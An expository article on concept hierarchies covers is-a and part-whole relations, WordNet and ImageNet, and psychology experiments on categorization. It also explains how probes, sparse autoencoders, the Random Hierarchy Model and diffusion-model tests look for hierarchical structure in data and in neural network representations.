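# Concept hierarchies in natural data and in learned representations

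## Taxonomies, part-whole hierarchies and learned representations

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts in levels, with general kinds above specific ones or wholes above their parts. Biologists, librarians and lexicographers have long built these hierarchies by hand. Researchers who study neural networks now ask whether training images and text have a similar structure, whether trained networks represent it in their activations, and whether interpretability tools should recover it.

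A photograph of an owl contains both kinds of hierarchy. The is-a relation links a specific kind to a more general one, such as owl to bird and bird to animal. The part-whole relation links a component to the thing it is part of, such as feather to wing and wing to owl. A set of is-a links forms a taxonomy. When two concepts in a taxonomy are directly linked, the more general one is the parent and the more specific one is the child, so bird is the parent of owl.

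### How the two relations differ

Linguists test for kind-of and part-of relations with sentence frames. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) count x as a kind of y if native speakers of English accept "An x is a (kind of) y", and as a part of y if they accept "A y has an x" or "An x is a part of y". Both relations are asymmetric, so a bird is not a kind of owl even though an owl is a kind of bird. Both are also transitive, although the part-of relation sometimes fails to be. For example, if an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, then an owl is a kind of animal.

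Taxonomies and part-whole hierarchies differ mainly in inheritance. A child in a taxonomy has all the features of its parent and at least one more that sets it apart. Birds have beaks and hatch from eggs, so owls do too, and a taxonomy can record these facts once for all birds. An owl's wing does not inherit the owl's features in this way, such as hunting at night or having hatched from an egg. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, set out the pattern as a syllogism. From "wings are parts of birds" and "birds are creatures", it follows that wings are parts of creatures, but not that wings are creatures.

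In an is-a hierarchy, a concept inherits the parts of the broader concepts above it. Miller and colleagues point out that a canary has a beak and wings because birds have them. Mistakes spread the same way, so if a lexicographer attaches wheels to "vehicle", sleds acquire wheels too. WordNet has a separate entry for wheeled vehicles to avoid this.

Location is an exception in part-whole hierarchies because it passes from the whole to its parts. If the owl is in a barn, so is its wing. Winston and colleagues explain this by ranking three relations by what they involve. Being inside something involves only inclusion, being a part also involves connection to the whole, and being a kind involves both of these plus similarity to the other members. When two premises state different relations from this ranking, the valid conclusion states the weaker one.

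The word "part" also covers several relations. Winston and colleagues distinguish six: a component of an object (handle and cup), a member of a collection (tree and forest), a portion of a mass (slice and pie), the stuff of an object (steel and bike), a feature of an activity (paying and shopping) and a place in an area (oasis and desert). On their account, a part of a part is also part of the whole as long as both relations are of the same type. A finger is part of a hand and the hand is part of a body, so the finger is part of the body. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department, because the arm is a component of Simpson while Simpson is a member of the department.

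The linguist D. A. Cruse had offered another explanation for some of the failures. A house has a door and the door has a handle, yet "the house has a handle" sounds wrong, perhaps because the handle moves only the door. Winston and colleagues reply that a Venturi valve acts only on the carburettor, yet it is still part of the car. Whichever account is right, a study that tests a network only on the parts of an object, such as an owl's wings, has not tested it on the members of a group, such as the owls in a flock.

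### Trees, WordNet and parse trees

A graph consists of nodes and links between them. In a concept hierarchy, each node is a concept and each link runs from parent to child. The graph is a tree if one node, the root, has no parent, and every other node has exactly one parent and can be reached from the root. The depth of a node is the number of links between it and the root, and the branching factor is the number of children per parent. A tree with a branching factor of 3 and a depth of 4 has 3⁴ = 81 nodes on its lowest level.

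Unlike a tree, a directed acyclic graph allows a node to have several parents, as long as no path along the links leads back to its starting point. A piano, for example, needs two parents because it is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. Miller and colleagues regard multiple parents as rare for kinds but common for parts, since a point can be part of an arrow, a dagger, a needle or a pencil. People's categories also depart from a strict tree in other ways. For instance, people treat some birds as better examples of birds than others.

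Researchers differ on how many parents a concept can have. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, allow at most one. Their animal taxonomy has 18 concepts at the bottom, such as cow and bat, 6 in the middle and 2 at the top, so each parent has three children on average. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, allow several parents and leave out redundant links, so a graph that links owl to bird and bird to animal has no direct link from owl to animal.

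Grandien and colleagues also include both relations in the same graph. Tennis lies under sport as a kind of it, and tennis racket lies under tennis as an aspect of it. They define both relations by the same condition, that the presence of the child typically implies the presence of the parent. This condition holds by definition for kinds, whereas for parts it depends on how often the part and the whole appear together. Every photograph of an owl is a photograph of a bird, but a photograph of a wing may show an aeroplane rather than a bird. Grandien and colleagues allow for a similar exception in their own example, since a racket may be for squash.

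Many studies take their reference taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English word meanings that George Miller's group at Princeton began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into synsets, each of which stands for one meaning, and links each synset to its parent, its children and sometimes its parts. As described in 1993, WordNet had about 48,800 noun synsets under 25 top-level concepts such as animal, artifact and food. The chain from canary to animal goes through finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate. Few chains are more than ten levels deep, and the deepest are that long because they include technical terms, such as equid and odd-toed ungulate in the chain from Shetland pony to "entity".

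WordNet's compilers arranged verbs by entailment and adjectives in many-dimensional spaces, rather than extending this design to the whole vocabulary. They warned that using a single principle for all word classes would misrepresent what people know. WordNet has pointers for three of the six part-whole relations that Winston and colleagues list: component, member and stuff.

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009 as a collection of photographs, each filed under a noun synset from the WordNet hierarchy. Its best-known subset has a thousand categories, none of which lies above another in the hierarchy. For example, it includes "great grey owl" but not "bird". If a classifier trained on this subset groups owls with other birds in its representation, that grouping was not given explicitly in the labels. But because the categories come from WordNet, agreement between the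 classifier and WordNet is not wholly independent evidence.

Text has a part-whole hierarchy in the parse tree, a diagram of how words make up phrases and phrases make up a sentence. In "The owl ruffled its feathers", the words "its feathers" form a noun phrase. That phrase and "ruffled" form a verb phrase, which combines with "the owl" to form the sentence. Each word or phrase belongs directly to one larger unit, so the structure is a tree, with "feathers" three links below the sentence. These links are part-whole relations, but the labels on the nodes express is-a relations. For example, "its feathers" is a noun phrase and shares the properties of noun phrases in general.

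### Representations and linear probes

A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors, called representations, layer by layer. For example, the language model GPT-2 small computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one) at each of its 12 layers. A single number need not stand for anything, so researchers look for concept directions, which are directions in the vector space along which a concept is more or less present. If **v** is a unit vector in the "bird" direction, the dot product **v**·**x** measures how strongly the concept "bird" is present in the representation **x**.

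A linear probe is a common way to find such a direction. The researcher collects representations of photographs with and without birds and fits a weight vector **w** and a constant c in the formula

$$p(\text{bird}\mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+c)}}$$

so that p comes out near 1 for the birds and near 0 for the rest. Photographs that played no role in the fitting then provide the test. If the probe passes, **w** serves as an estimate of the bird direction; Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, treat probe weights of this kind as the true direction of a concept.

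A probe trained to tell photographs of birds from other photographs picks up whatever separates the two sets, so if most of the birds have sky behind them, its weight vector **w** will partly reflect sky. With hundreds of dimensions and few examples, a probe can also fit meaningless labels, so careful researchers repeat the procedure with shuffled labels as a null baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders

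A probe requires a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any. It is a small model trained to rebuild a representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Cao and colleagues write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(W^{e}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{d}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}$$

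Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. The encoder matrix Wᵉ has one row per latent and gives each latent a raw score. The activation function σ sets negative scores to zero, and in some designs it also sets all but the k largest to zero. The resulting values are the activations **f**(**x**). The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's dictionary vector, a column of Wᵈ, and adds the results to the offset **b**. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² small, usually with an extra term that helps unused latents become active again.

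Sparsity, the requirement that few latents be active at once, can come from σ itself or from a penalty added to the loss. Guo and colleagues use the penalty λ‖**f**‖₁, a constant times the sum of the absolute activations. The usual measure of sparsity is L₀, the average number of active latents per input.

In a toy example with two dimensions and three latents, the owl photograph has the representation **x** = (3, 1) and **b** = (1, 0), so **x** − **b** = (2, 1). The dictionary vectors, which are also the encoder rows in this example, are (1, 0) for a latent that fires on birds, (0, 1) for one that fires on owls and (−0.6, 0.8) for one that fires on cars.

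- The raw scores are 2, 1 and −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. After σ the activations are (2, 1, 0).
- The reconstruction is (1, 0) + 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), with an error of 0 and two active latents.
- If σ keeps only the largest score, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is 1.
- With λ = 0.1, the two-latent solution costs 0 + 0.1·3 = 0.3 and the one-latent solution costs 1 + 0.1·2 = 1.2, so for this dictionary the penalty leaves both latents active.

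Actual dictionaries are much larger. Guo and colleagues give each of their SAEs 10,000 latents for representations of 768 numbers. These latents have no assigned meanings at first, and someone names them "bird", "owl" or "car" after inspecting the inputs on which they fire. In the toy case, the bird latent and the owl latent are both active on the owl, as a taxonomy would require. The loss does not enforce this, and in trained SAEs the general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one does, which researchers call absorption.

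### Three claims about hierarchy

Papers on this subject often conflate three claims: that the data are hierarchical, that a network's representation mirrors the hierarchy, and that the network uses the hierarchy in its computation. Within two sentences, for example, Cao and colleagues cite both the "inherent hierarchical structure of real-world concepts" and the observation that language models appear to organise concepts hierarchically as reasons for building hierarchy into an SAE. One of these claims can be true when another is false, and each requires different evidence.

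A researcher could in principle determine whether the data are hierarchical by studying photographs and sentences directly, without any network. WordNet records which sentences English speakers accept, which is not enough to determine whether pictures of owls have more in common with pictures of sparrows than with pictures of cars, or whether the words that surround "owl" in text also tend to surround "bird".

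The claim about representations concerns vectors, and would be true if, for example, the vectors for owls and sparrows shared a bird component that those for cars lacked. Probes, SAEs and distance measurements can all provide evidence for or against it. Structure in the data does not imply that the vectors are hierarchical, because a classifier could work perfectly well with a thousand categories all equally far apart. A hierarchy in the vectors also would not prove that the images have one, since it may have come from the training labels or text captions.

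Testing whether a network uses a concept hierarchy requires intervening on its representations. If the network relies on the link from owl to bird, removing the bird component from its representation of an owl should disrupt its answers about feathers and eggs but not its answers about hunting at night. A probe cannot show this reliance, because later layers may not use information that a probe can easily decode.

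Guo and colleagues made edits of this general kind to GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned on questions about is-a links and about facts at the most specific level of a taxonomy. They trained a stack of three SAEs on the model's representations, one per level, with a loss that pushes a parent's latent to be active whenever a child's is. They then changed single latents and ran the rest of the model to get its answer. Suppressing a concept reduced accuracy on questions about it to 0–2%, while accuracy on other concepts stayed at 91–100%. Swapping one concept for another produced the corresponding change in the answer 25.5 percentage points more often than with the comparison SAEs.

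These edits show that the model's answers depend on the altered part of the representation, but they are weaker evidence that the representation is hierarchical. Even if the model stored a flat list of 18 animals, someone could delete "cow" without affecting "bat". Edits to the upper levels are a better test, because changing "mammal" should alter the answers for cows, antelopes and bats together. The experimenters also taught the taxonomy to the model through fine-tuning and to the SAEs through the loss, so a network with ordinary training might not use such a taxonomy.

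## What human judgement and annotation say about concept trees

The taxonomies that researchers look for in networks usually come from people, through databases such as WordNet or experiments in which people judge words or pictures. Psychologists began testing in the 1960s whether people's concepts form a tree, and found that a tree fits some concepts much better than others.

### Verification times and typicality

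Collins and Quillian proposed in 1969 that people store concepts in a tree of is-a links and store each fact only once, at the most general concept it applies to. In this model, "breathes" is stored at "animal" and "is yellow" at "canary". To confirm that a canary breathes, a person has to go from canary to bird to animal, so this should take longer than confirming that a canary is yellow. Participants read short sentences of this kind and pressed a button to judge each one true or false. Each extra link added about 75 milliseconds to their response time.

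Later experiments showed that the number of links between two concepts in the tree does not determine how long people take to confirm that one is a kind of the other. Robins and penguins are both birds, but people confirm this faster for robins. Rips, Shoben and Smith (1973) reported that people also confirmed "a dog is an animal" faster than "a dog is a mammal", although mammal is closer to dog in the tree. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) reported that typical members of a category share many attributes with its other members and few with rival categories. In artificial categories, people learned such members more easily and identified them faster.

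Smith, Shoben and Rips therefore dropped the links. In their model each concept is a list of features, and the hierarchy exists only in the overlap between the lists. A person decides that a canary is an animal by finding the features of animals among those of canaries.

Familiar words make it hard to choose between these models, because people may have memorised that whales are mammals. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this by teaching people invented categories arranged in four levels. In one of their four experiments, participants memorised sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs" and then judged whether sentences that required one, two or three links were true. Correct answers to true sentences took 3.3, 5.3 and 6.9 seconds, and accuracy fell from 87% for one link to just under 70% for two or three.

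The other three experiments did not show this pattern. When participants learned the categories from pictures of artificial bugs, or saw the whole tree as a diagram, they were fastest on the sentences that spanned the most links. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can follow is-a links up a tree but avoid doing so when they know anything else about the categories. Their participants learned small hierarchies in a single session, so the result is only indirect evidence about concepts that people have used for years.

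### The basic level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, asked whether some levels of a taxonomy matter more than others. They gave 200 students the names of objects from nine taxonomies and asked them to list attributes. Each name went to 20 students, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. For man-made objects and fruit, the number of shared attributes rose sharply from the top level to the middle, and only a little below that.

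| Taxonomy, with examples of the lower levels | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Furniture (chair, kitchen chair) | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Clothing (pants, Levis) | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Vehicle (car, sports car) | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fish (trout, rainbow trout) | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Bird (eagle, bald eagle) | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

Rosch and colleagues call the level of "chair" and "car" the basic level. They explain it by cue validity, which measures how well an attribute predicts a category. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum over the attributes its members share:

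$$V(c)=\sum_{a \in A(c)} P(c\mid a)$$

Suppose that chairs share four attributes and that each one makes it 60% likely that an object is a chair. The sum of these probabilities is V(chair) = 2.4. If furniture shares only one attribute, V(furniture) cannot exceed 1. Kitchen chairs share the same four attributes and perhaps a fifth, but the first four predict "kitchen chair" poorly because other chairs have them too. If the probabilities are 0.1 for each of those four and 0.6 for the fifth, V(kitchen chair) = 1.0. The middle level, chair, has the highest V because its members share many attributes that other categories lack.

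Many of these attributes are parts. In *Objects, parts, and categories*, Tversky and Hemenway found that people list many part names at the basic level and few above it. People can name the seat, legs and back of a chair, but furniture in general has no such set of parts. Hierarchies of kinds and hierarchies of parts are therefore connected in people's descriptions, and a network that appears to have grouped objects by kind may have grouped them by visible parts.

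Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level to be at eagle, trout and maple, based on studies of plant and animal names, but the students they tested treated bird, fish and tree as basic. They suggest that a fish specialist might have listed enough attributes to move the level down to trout. If so, the most informative level depends on what a person knows as well as on the animals.

The study is stronger evidence for a preferred level than for a tree, because the experimenters selected concepts that formed tidy trees. They excluded food because it cuts across too many other categories. They also required five judges to agree on a single parent for every item, and only nine of the 13 candidate taxonomies met this and the other criteria.

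### Is-a judgements that do not chain

In a taxonomy, if a car seat is a chair and a chair is furniture, a car seat must be furniture. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) tested whether people accept this. Twenty students rated whether each of 80 objects belonged to one of five narrower categories, such as chair or lamp, and whether the objects and the narrower categories were furniture. Ten students said that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but that a car seat is not furniture. Across all objects, 22% of the relevant cases showed the same inconsistency. A second experiment with 22 students and eight broad categories, including machines and sports, gave 21%.

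Because Hampton chose the objects so that about a quarter of them would break transitivity, these percentages do not estimate how often is-a judgements fail in general. The experiments do show that such failures exist and that people are consistent about them, since most of the intransitive answers were about the same objects.

One objection is that the words may have changed meaning, since a car headlight may be a "lamp" only in a loose sense. Hampton reasoned that students who kept to the strict sense would deny both that a headlight is a lamp and that it is furniture. Among the 44 most contested objects, students rejected both memberships 230 times but accepted both 232 times, so ambiguity explains at most about half of the objects. Winston and colleagues also note that "furniture" is partly a name for a collection of things that people use together. This may explain some failures for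 chairs, but not those for machines.

Hampton's explanation is that people judge by similarity. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it, and a chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and stands in a home. These features barely overlap, so a car seat can resemble a chair without resembling furniture. On this account, "a chair is furniture" means that chairs typically are, and Hampton expected that most of his students would have denied that all chairs are furniture if he had asked them. He also cites a study of folk plant names in which speakers called a scrub oak an oak, and an oak a tree, but did not call a scrub oak a tree.

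People are sometimes unsure whether an item belongs to a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answers on such items between sessions. In a taxonomy that allows only yes or no for each link, the links for these items record a decision that the editor had to make.

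### Foods with two parents

People classify food, which Rosch and colleagues left out, under several taxonomies at once. In the seven studies of *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) asked people to name categories for foods, rate foods as members of categories and sort foods into groups. People used both kinds, such as vegetables and meats, and occasions, such as breakfast foods and snacks. They sorted mostly by kind, and kinds came to mind more readily. Both were useful for inference, but a food's kind is a better guide to what it contains, and its occasion is a better guide to when people eat it.

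Murphy and Ross (1999), in *Induction with cross-classified categories*, give the example of a bagel, which is both a bread and a breakfast food. Neither category contains the other, since some breakfast foods are not breads and many breads are eaten at dinner. A directed acyclic graph can keep both links, but distances measured along them will then mix two kinds of relatedness. Nguyen and Murphy (2003), in *An Apple is More Than Just a Fruit*, found that children of four and seven could already place the same food in both kinds of category.

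Part-whole links do not always form a single hierarchy either. Winston and colleagues describe six part-whole relations and, for each of the 15 ways to pair them, give an example where two links hold but the link they should imply does not. For instance, a refrigerator is part of a kitchen and a kitchen is part of a house, but few people would call the refrigerator part of the house. Their argument relies on the reader's judgement of example sentences, some of which are ambiguous. "The Capitol is part of Washington" could mean that the Capitol is a place in an area, a component of a city or a member of a group of buildings.

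### Trees, chains, rings and grids

Foods and car seats show that a tree can be the wrong shape, but they do not show which shape would be better. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, developed a method that compares several shapes on the same data. Their method distinguishes a form F, such as "tree" or "ring", from a structure S, which is one particular graph of that form with the items placed on its nodes. Given data D, it looks for the pair with the highest probability:

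$$P(S,F\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid S)\,P(S\mid F)\,P(F)$$

P(F) is equal for all forms, so the other two terms decide the result. P(D|S) is high when items that are close together in the graph have similar features. P(S|F) is zero if the graph does not have form F, and otherwise falls with each additional node. It also divides a form's probability among all the graphs the form allows. Every chain is also a very narrow grid, for example, but there are more possible grids than chains, so each grid has a lower prior probability. A more flexible form scores higher only if it fits the data well enough to make up for this.

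Data can favour a tree over a chain when many features belong to single species or to nested groups of species. Suppose robin, eagle, dog and cat sit on a chain in that order, and only eagles have a certain feature. The feature's value changes twice along the chain, once on each side of the eagle. In a tree where every animal has its own branch, the value changes only once, on the eagle's branch. With many such features, the tree needs fewer changes, and its better fit can outweigh the penalty for its extra nodes. Votes in a court can favour a chain instead. If judges differ mainly in how liberal or conservative they are, most votes split them at one point on a line, and the chain needs only one change for each of those votes.

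The method searches for the best graph by starting with all items on one node and repeatedly splitting nodes. Each form has its own splitting rule. In a chain, for example, a node becomes two linked neighbours. The method combines two chains to make a grid, and a chain with a ring to make a cylinder. It repeats the search for each form and compares the best graph from each.

Data on animals' biological features produced a tree. Votes of US Supreme Court justices produced a chain from liberal to conservative, and similarity judgements of colours produced a ring. Images of faces that varied in race and masculinity produced a grid, and distances between world cities produced a cylinder, with latitude along its length and longitude around it. A version of the method for relations between individuals found separate cliques among prisoners, based on the friends they named, and a ranking in a troop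 of monkeys.

This is better evidence for a tree than ordinary hierarchical clustering, which produces a tree from any data, including random numbers. Here the method compared trees with other forms, and another form scored higher on most of the data sets. The result also depended on the number of features per animal. With only five, the method returned a set of separate groups. With 20 it returned a tree, and with more it returned a tree with more branches.

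Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The emergence of organizing structure in conceptual representation*, object that the 2008 method is given its list of forms in advance, so it cannot discover one that is not on the list. Their alternative searches a much wider range of graphs, favoring those with few links, and can describe domains that have no simple form. The 2008 method also chooses a single form for each data set. This suits animals better than foods, which can be grouped by kind or by occasion, and each grouping would need its own graph.

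### WordNet, ImageNet and part labels as ground truth

WordNet's editors had to settle many of these questions by hand. In version 3.0, "dog" has two parents, canine and domestic animal. Canine describes what dogs are, and domestic animal describes their role among people, much as "bread" and "breakfast food" do for the bagel. The route from dog to the root has 13 links through canine and eight through domestic animal. The canine route is longer because it includes zoological terms such as placental and chordate. Studies that measure similarity by counting links therefore depend on how much technical vocabulary the editors added to each branch. WordNet also does not mark which level is basic.

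To fill WordNet's categories with pictures for ImageNet, researchers collected candidate photographs from search engines and asked online workers whether each one showed a given category. The workers did not check the is-a links between categories, so their millions of answers add no evidence for the tree. Some labels are also hard to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which are separate categories in the thousand-category subset.

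How specific the labels are affects what a network learns. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, compared two copies of a 2015 image classifier, one trained on ImageNet's thousand narrow labels, such as Dalmatian, and the other on 308 basic-level labels, such as dog. When they clustered each network's representations, they found no clear hierarchy in the first but three main branches in the second: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. Dogs had their own branch because they make up over 10% of ImageNet, which reflects its compilers' choices rather than how common dogs are.

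The basic-level classifier also explained 57% of the variance in people's similarity ratings, compared with 38% for the other classifier. But Peterson and colleagues note that in earlier work, a different network trained only on narrow labels did about as well as the basic-level classifier. Coarser labels are therefore not necessary for a good match with human judgements.

Image sets with part labels depend even more on their designers, since no standard list of parts exists. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, marks 15 parts on each bird, including the nape, the crown and each eye. PartImageNet, which adds parts to some ImageNet categories, divides a bird into head, body, wing, foot and tail. It labels both beaks and eyes as "head", so a network that separates them perfectly scores no higher for doing so. ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, labels a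 door as an object in a room but as a part on a car. These labels are good evidence of where a wing is in a photograph, but weak evidence that birds have five parts rather than 15.

Rosch and colleagues believed that their results described the world and not only people's ideas about it. To check, they had two people describe 20 real or pictured examples of each of nine objects. The descriptions included every attribute on the corrected lists that other participants had produced from memory. But both people knew what they were looking at and wrote in English, so attributes such as "has feathers" already depended on human concepts. Another experiment used images more directly. Rosch and colleagues overlaid outline drawings of objects, measured the overlap, and found that the basic level is the most general level at which members of a category look alike. This experiment still depended on human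 judgement, because they had already cut out the objects and sorted them by name.

The face images that Kemp and Tenenbaum used are a similar case. The distances between them came directly from pixels, but the images formed a grid because someone had deliberately varied two properties. We cannot tell from people's judgements whether the pixels of unsorted photographs have a tree structure, or whether word counts in text follow distances in WordNet.

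## Statistical tests for hierarchy in images and text

Arguments for part-whole structure in data usually begin with examples. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (Mézard, 2023) describes a photograph of a lecture hall as students at desks, each student as a head, chest and arms, and each head as eyes, nose, mouth and hair. Such descriptions depend on the words people have for parts, so physicists have looked for evidence that depends less on those words. They define an artificial data source with a known hierarchy, work out what some procedure would do to its data, and apply the same procedure to photographs and text. Matching results support hierarchy only if data without a hierarchy behave differently.

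### The Random Hierarchy Model

The usual artificial source is the Random Hierarchy Model, which Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024 to study how networks learn hierarchical data. It expands a class label into a string of visible symbols in L steps. At each step, rules replace every symbol with s symbols from the level below, so the final string has sᴸ symbols. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m alternative rules. The rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no two rules at the same level produce the same combination. The symbols between the class label and the visible string are hidden variables.

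A tiny version with L = 2, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2 has three classes (a, b, c), three hidden symbols (d, e, f) and three visible symbols (g, h, i):

| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | de | fd |
| b | ef | dd |
| c | fe | ee |
| d | gh | ig |
| e | hh | gi |
| f | hi | ih |

We generate a string by picking a class at random, say a, and one of its rules, say de. We then pick a rule for each hidden symbol, such as ig for d and hh for e, which gives "ighh". We can also trace the steps backwards, because only d produces ig, only e produces hh, and only a produces de. Each class can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, so only 24 of the 81 possible four-letter strings occur.

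This model links wholes to their parts. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, compare the class to a snow leopard, the symbols below it to the head and paws, and the next level to ears, eyes and mouth. The model contains no taxonomy, and its rules are random, so an "owl" class would have no more in common with a "sparrow" class than with a "car" class. Data could therefore match the model even if owls and sparrows shared no parent category. Evidence about taxonomies in text has to come from other measurements, such as comparing word co-occurrence with distances in WordNet.

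### The forward-backward test

The main test uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. It has three steps:

1. Add noise to a photograph or text up to a chosen time t, where t = 0 means no noise and t = T means nothing but noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in small random steps. This produces a new, clean example that may differ from the original.
3. Compare the two, and repeat for many values of t.

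For photographs, the noisy version is

$$\mathbf{x}_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\boldsymbol{\eta}$$

where **x**₀ is the original, **η** is random noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 to about 0 as t increases. For text, the noise consists of masking a fraction t/T of the tokens.

In the tiny example, a perfect denoiser would always restore "ighh" if the first letter were masked, because ig is the only pair in the rules that ends in g. If the second letter is masked instead, "ighh" and "ihhh" are equally likely. In "ihhh", the pair ih comes from f, and fe belongs to class c, so changing one of the four letters has changed the class from a to c.

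Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart calculated what happens in much deeper trees. They used belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree and gives exact answers when the rules are known. Let p be the probability that the algorithm assigns to the original symbol at one level, based on the visible symbols beneath it. Averaged over random rules, the probability one level up is

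$$p'=\frac{q+cf(1-q)}{q+f(1-q)}$$

Here q = pˢ is the probability of the original combination of s symbols one level down, c = (m − 1)/(mv − 1) is the chance that a different permitted combination comes from the same symbol, and f is approximately m/v^(s−1), the share of all possible combinations that the rules produce. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is about 0.25, and p rises from level to level if it starts above a threshold just under 0.3 and falls if it starts below. For example, a starting value of 0.4 rises to 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60 at the next three levels and continues towards 1, while 0.2 falls to 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09 and continues towards 1/32, the level of chance.

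In a deep tree, a small increase in noise near this line is therefore enough to make the class unrecoverable. Symbols near the bottom of the tree change gradually, with no such threshold. The threshold exists only if sf is below 1, meaning the rules leave enough combinations unused that errors in a symbol can be corrected from its neighbours. If sf is above 1, even slight noise destroys all information about the class in a deep enough tree.

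### The class transition in photographs

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart ran the test on ImageNet photographs with a 2021 diffusion model that receives no class label. With little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. With more noise, the leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and then a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car became a sofa whose armrests were shaped like the car's headlights.

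To measure the effect, they passed 10,000 photographs, ten from each class, and their regenerated versions through ConvNeXt, an image classifier from 2022. At every layer they computed the cosine similarity between the two representations, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The early layers of such a classifier respond to small local features, and the last layer gives a score for each class.

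Similarity in the early layers fell gradually from the start. Similarity in the class scores held until about t = T/2 and then dropped sharply. After the drop, the order of the layers was reversed, with the early layers the most similar. Three versions of ResNet, an older classifier, showed the same pattern, as did a seven-layer network trained on strings from a Random Hierarchy Model with seven levels.

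The reversal is the more surprising result. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues ran the test on photographs of faces and concluded from individual images that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. The ConvNeXt measurements suggest that small features can remain after the object they belonged to is gone, just as three letters remained when "ighh" changed to "ihhh".

This evidence is indirect, because Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart use the classifier's layers as a stand-in for levels of the hierarchy. A high similarity in an early layer does not show that an ear or a headlight has survived, since similar colours and textures could also produce it. The researchers suggest that future work use image segmentation to extract the parts and track them instead.

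### Blocks that change together

*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) tested a second prediction, about where the changes occur. When a hidden variable changes, many of the visible symbols beneath it change together as a block. The higher the variable is in the tree, the larger the block should be.

For text, they set σᵢ to +1 if the token at position i changed and to −1 if it did not. The correlation between changes at positions i and j is

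$$C_{ij}=\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle-\langle\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets are averages over repeated runs from the same original. After averaging C over many originals, they compute the susceptibility:

$$\chi=\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

The susceptibility χ measures the typical size of a block. Suppose each of four tokens is equally likely to change. If they change independently, χ = 1. If they change in two pairs, χ = 2, and if all four always change together, χ = 4. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which changes remain correlated.

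In an infinitely deep Random Hierarchy Model, the correlation length becomes infinite at the noise level where the class is lost:

$$\xi\sim|\epsilon-\epsilon^*|^{-\nu}$$

Here ε is the noise level and ε* is its value at the transition. The formula follows from the recursion for p. Close to the dividing line, p's distance from it grows by a constant factor F′ at each level. The closer the noise is to ε*, the more levels p needs to get clearly above or below the line. A hidden variable ℓ levels up covers s^ℓ visible symbols, which gives ν = log s / log F′. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, Sclocchi and colleagues put ν at about 1.78, so halving the distance to the transition more than triples the correlation length.

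Simulations with this model agreed with the calculation. The susceptibility peaked at ε ≈ 0.74, where the class was lost. When the researchers masked symbols instead, it peaked at about 30% masking, again close to the class transition.

For real text, Sclocchi and colleagues took 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They masked different fractions of each passage, with 50 random maskings for each fraction, and filled the gaps with a masked diffusion language model from 2024. In a passage about a Korean War battle, masking 10% of the tokens changed isolated words, such as "food" to "tanks". Masking 70% changed whole clauses and replaced the mortar barrages with farm crews and miners. The correlation length and the susceptibility both peaked at about t = 0.6T, where the correlation length was 7–8 tokens.

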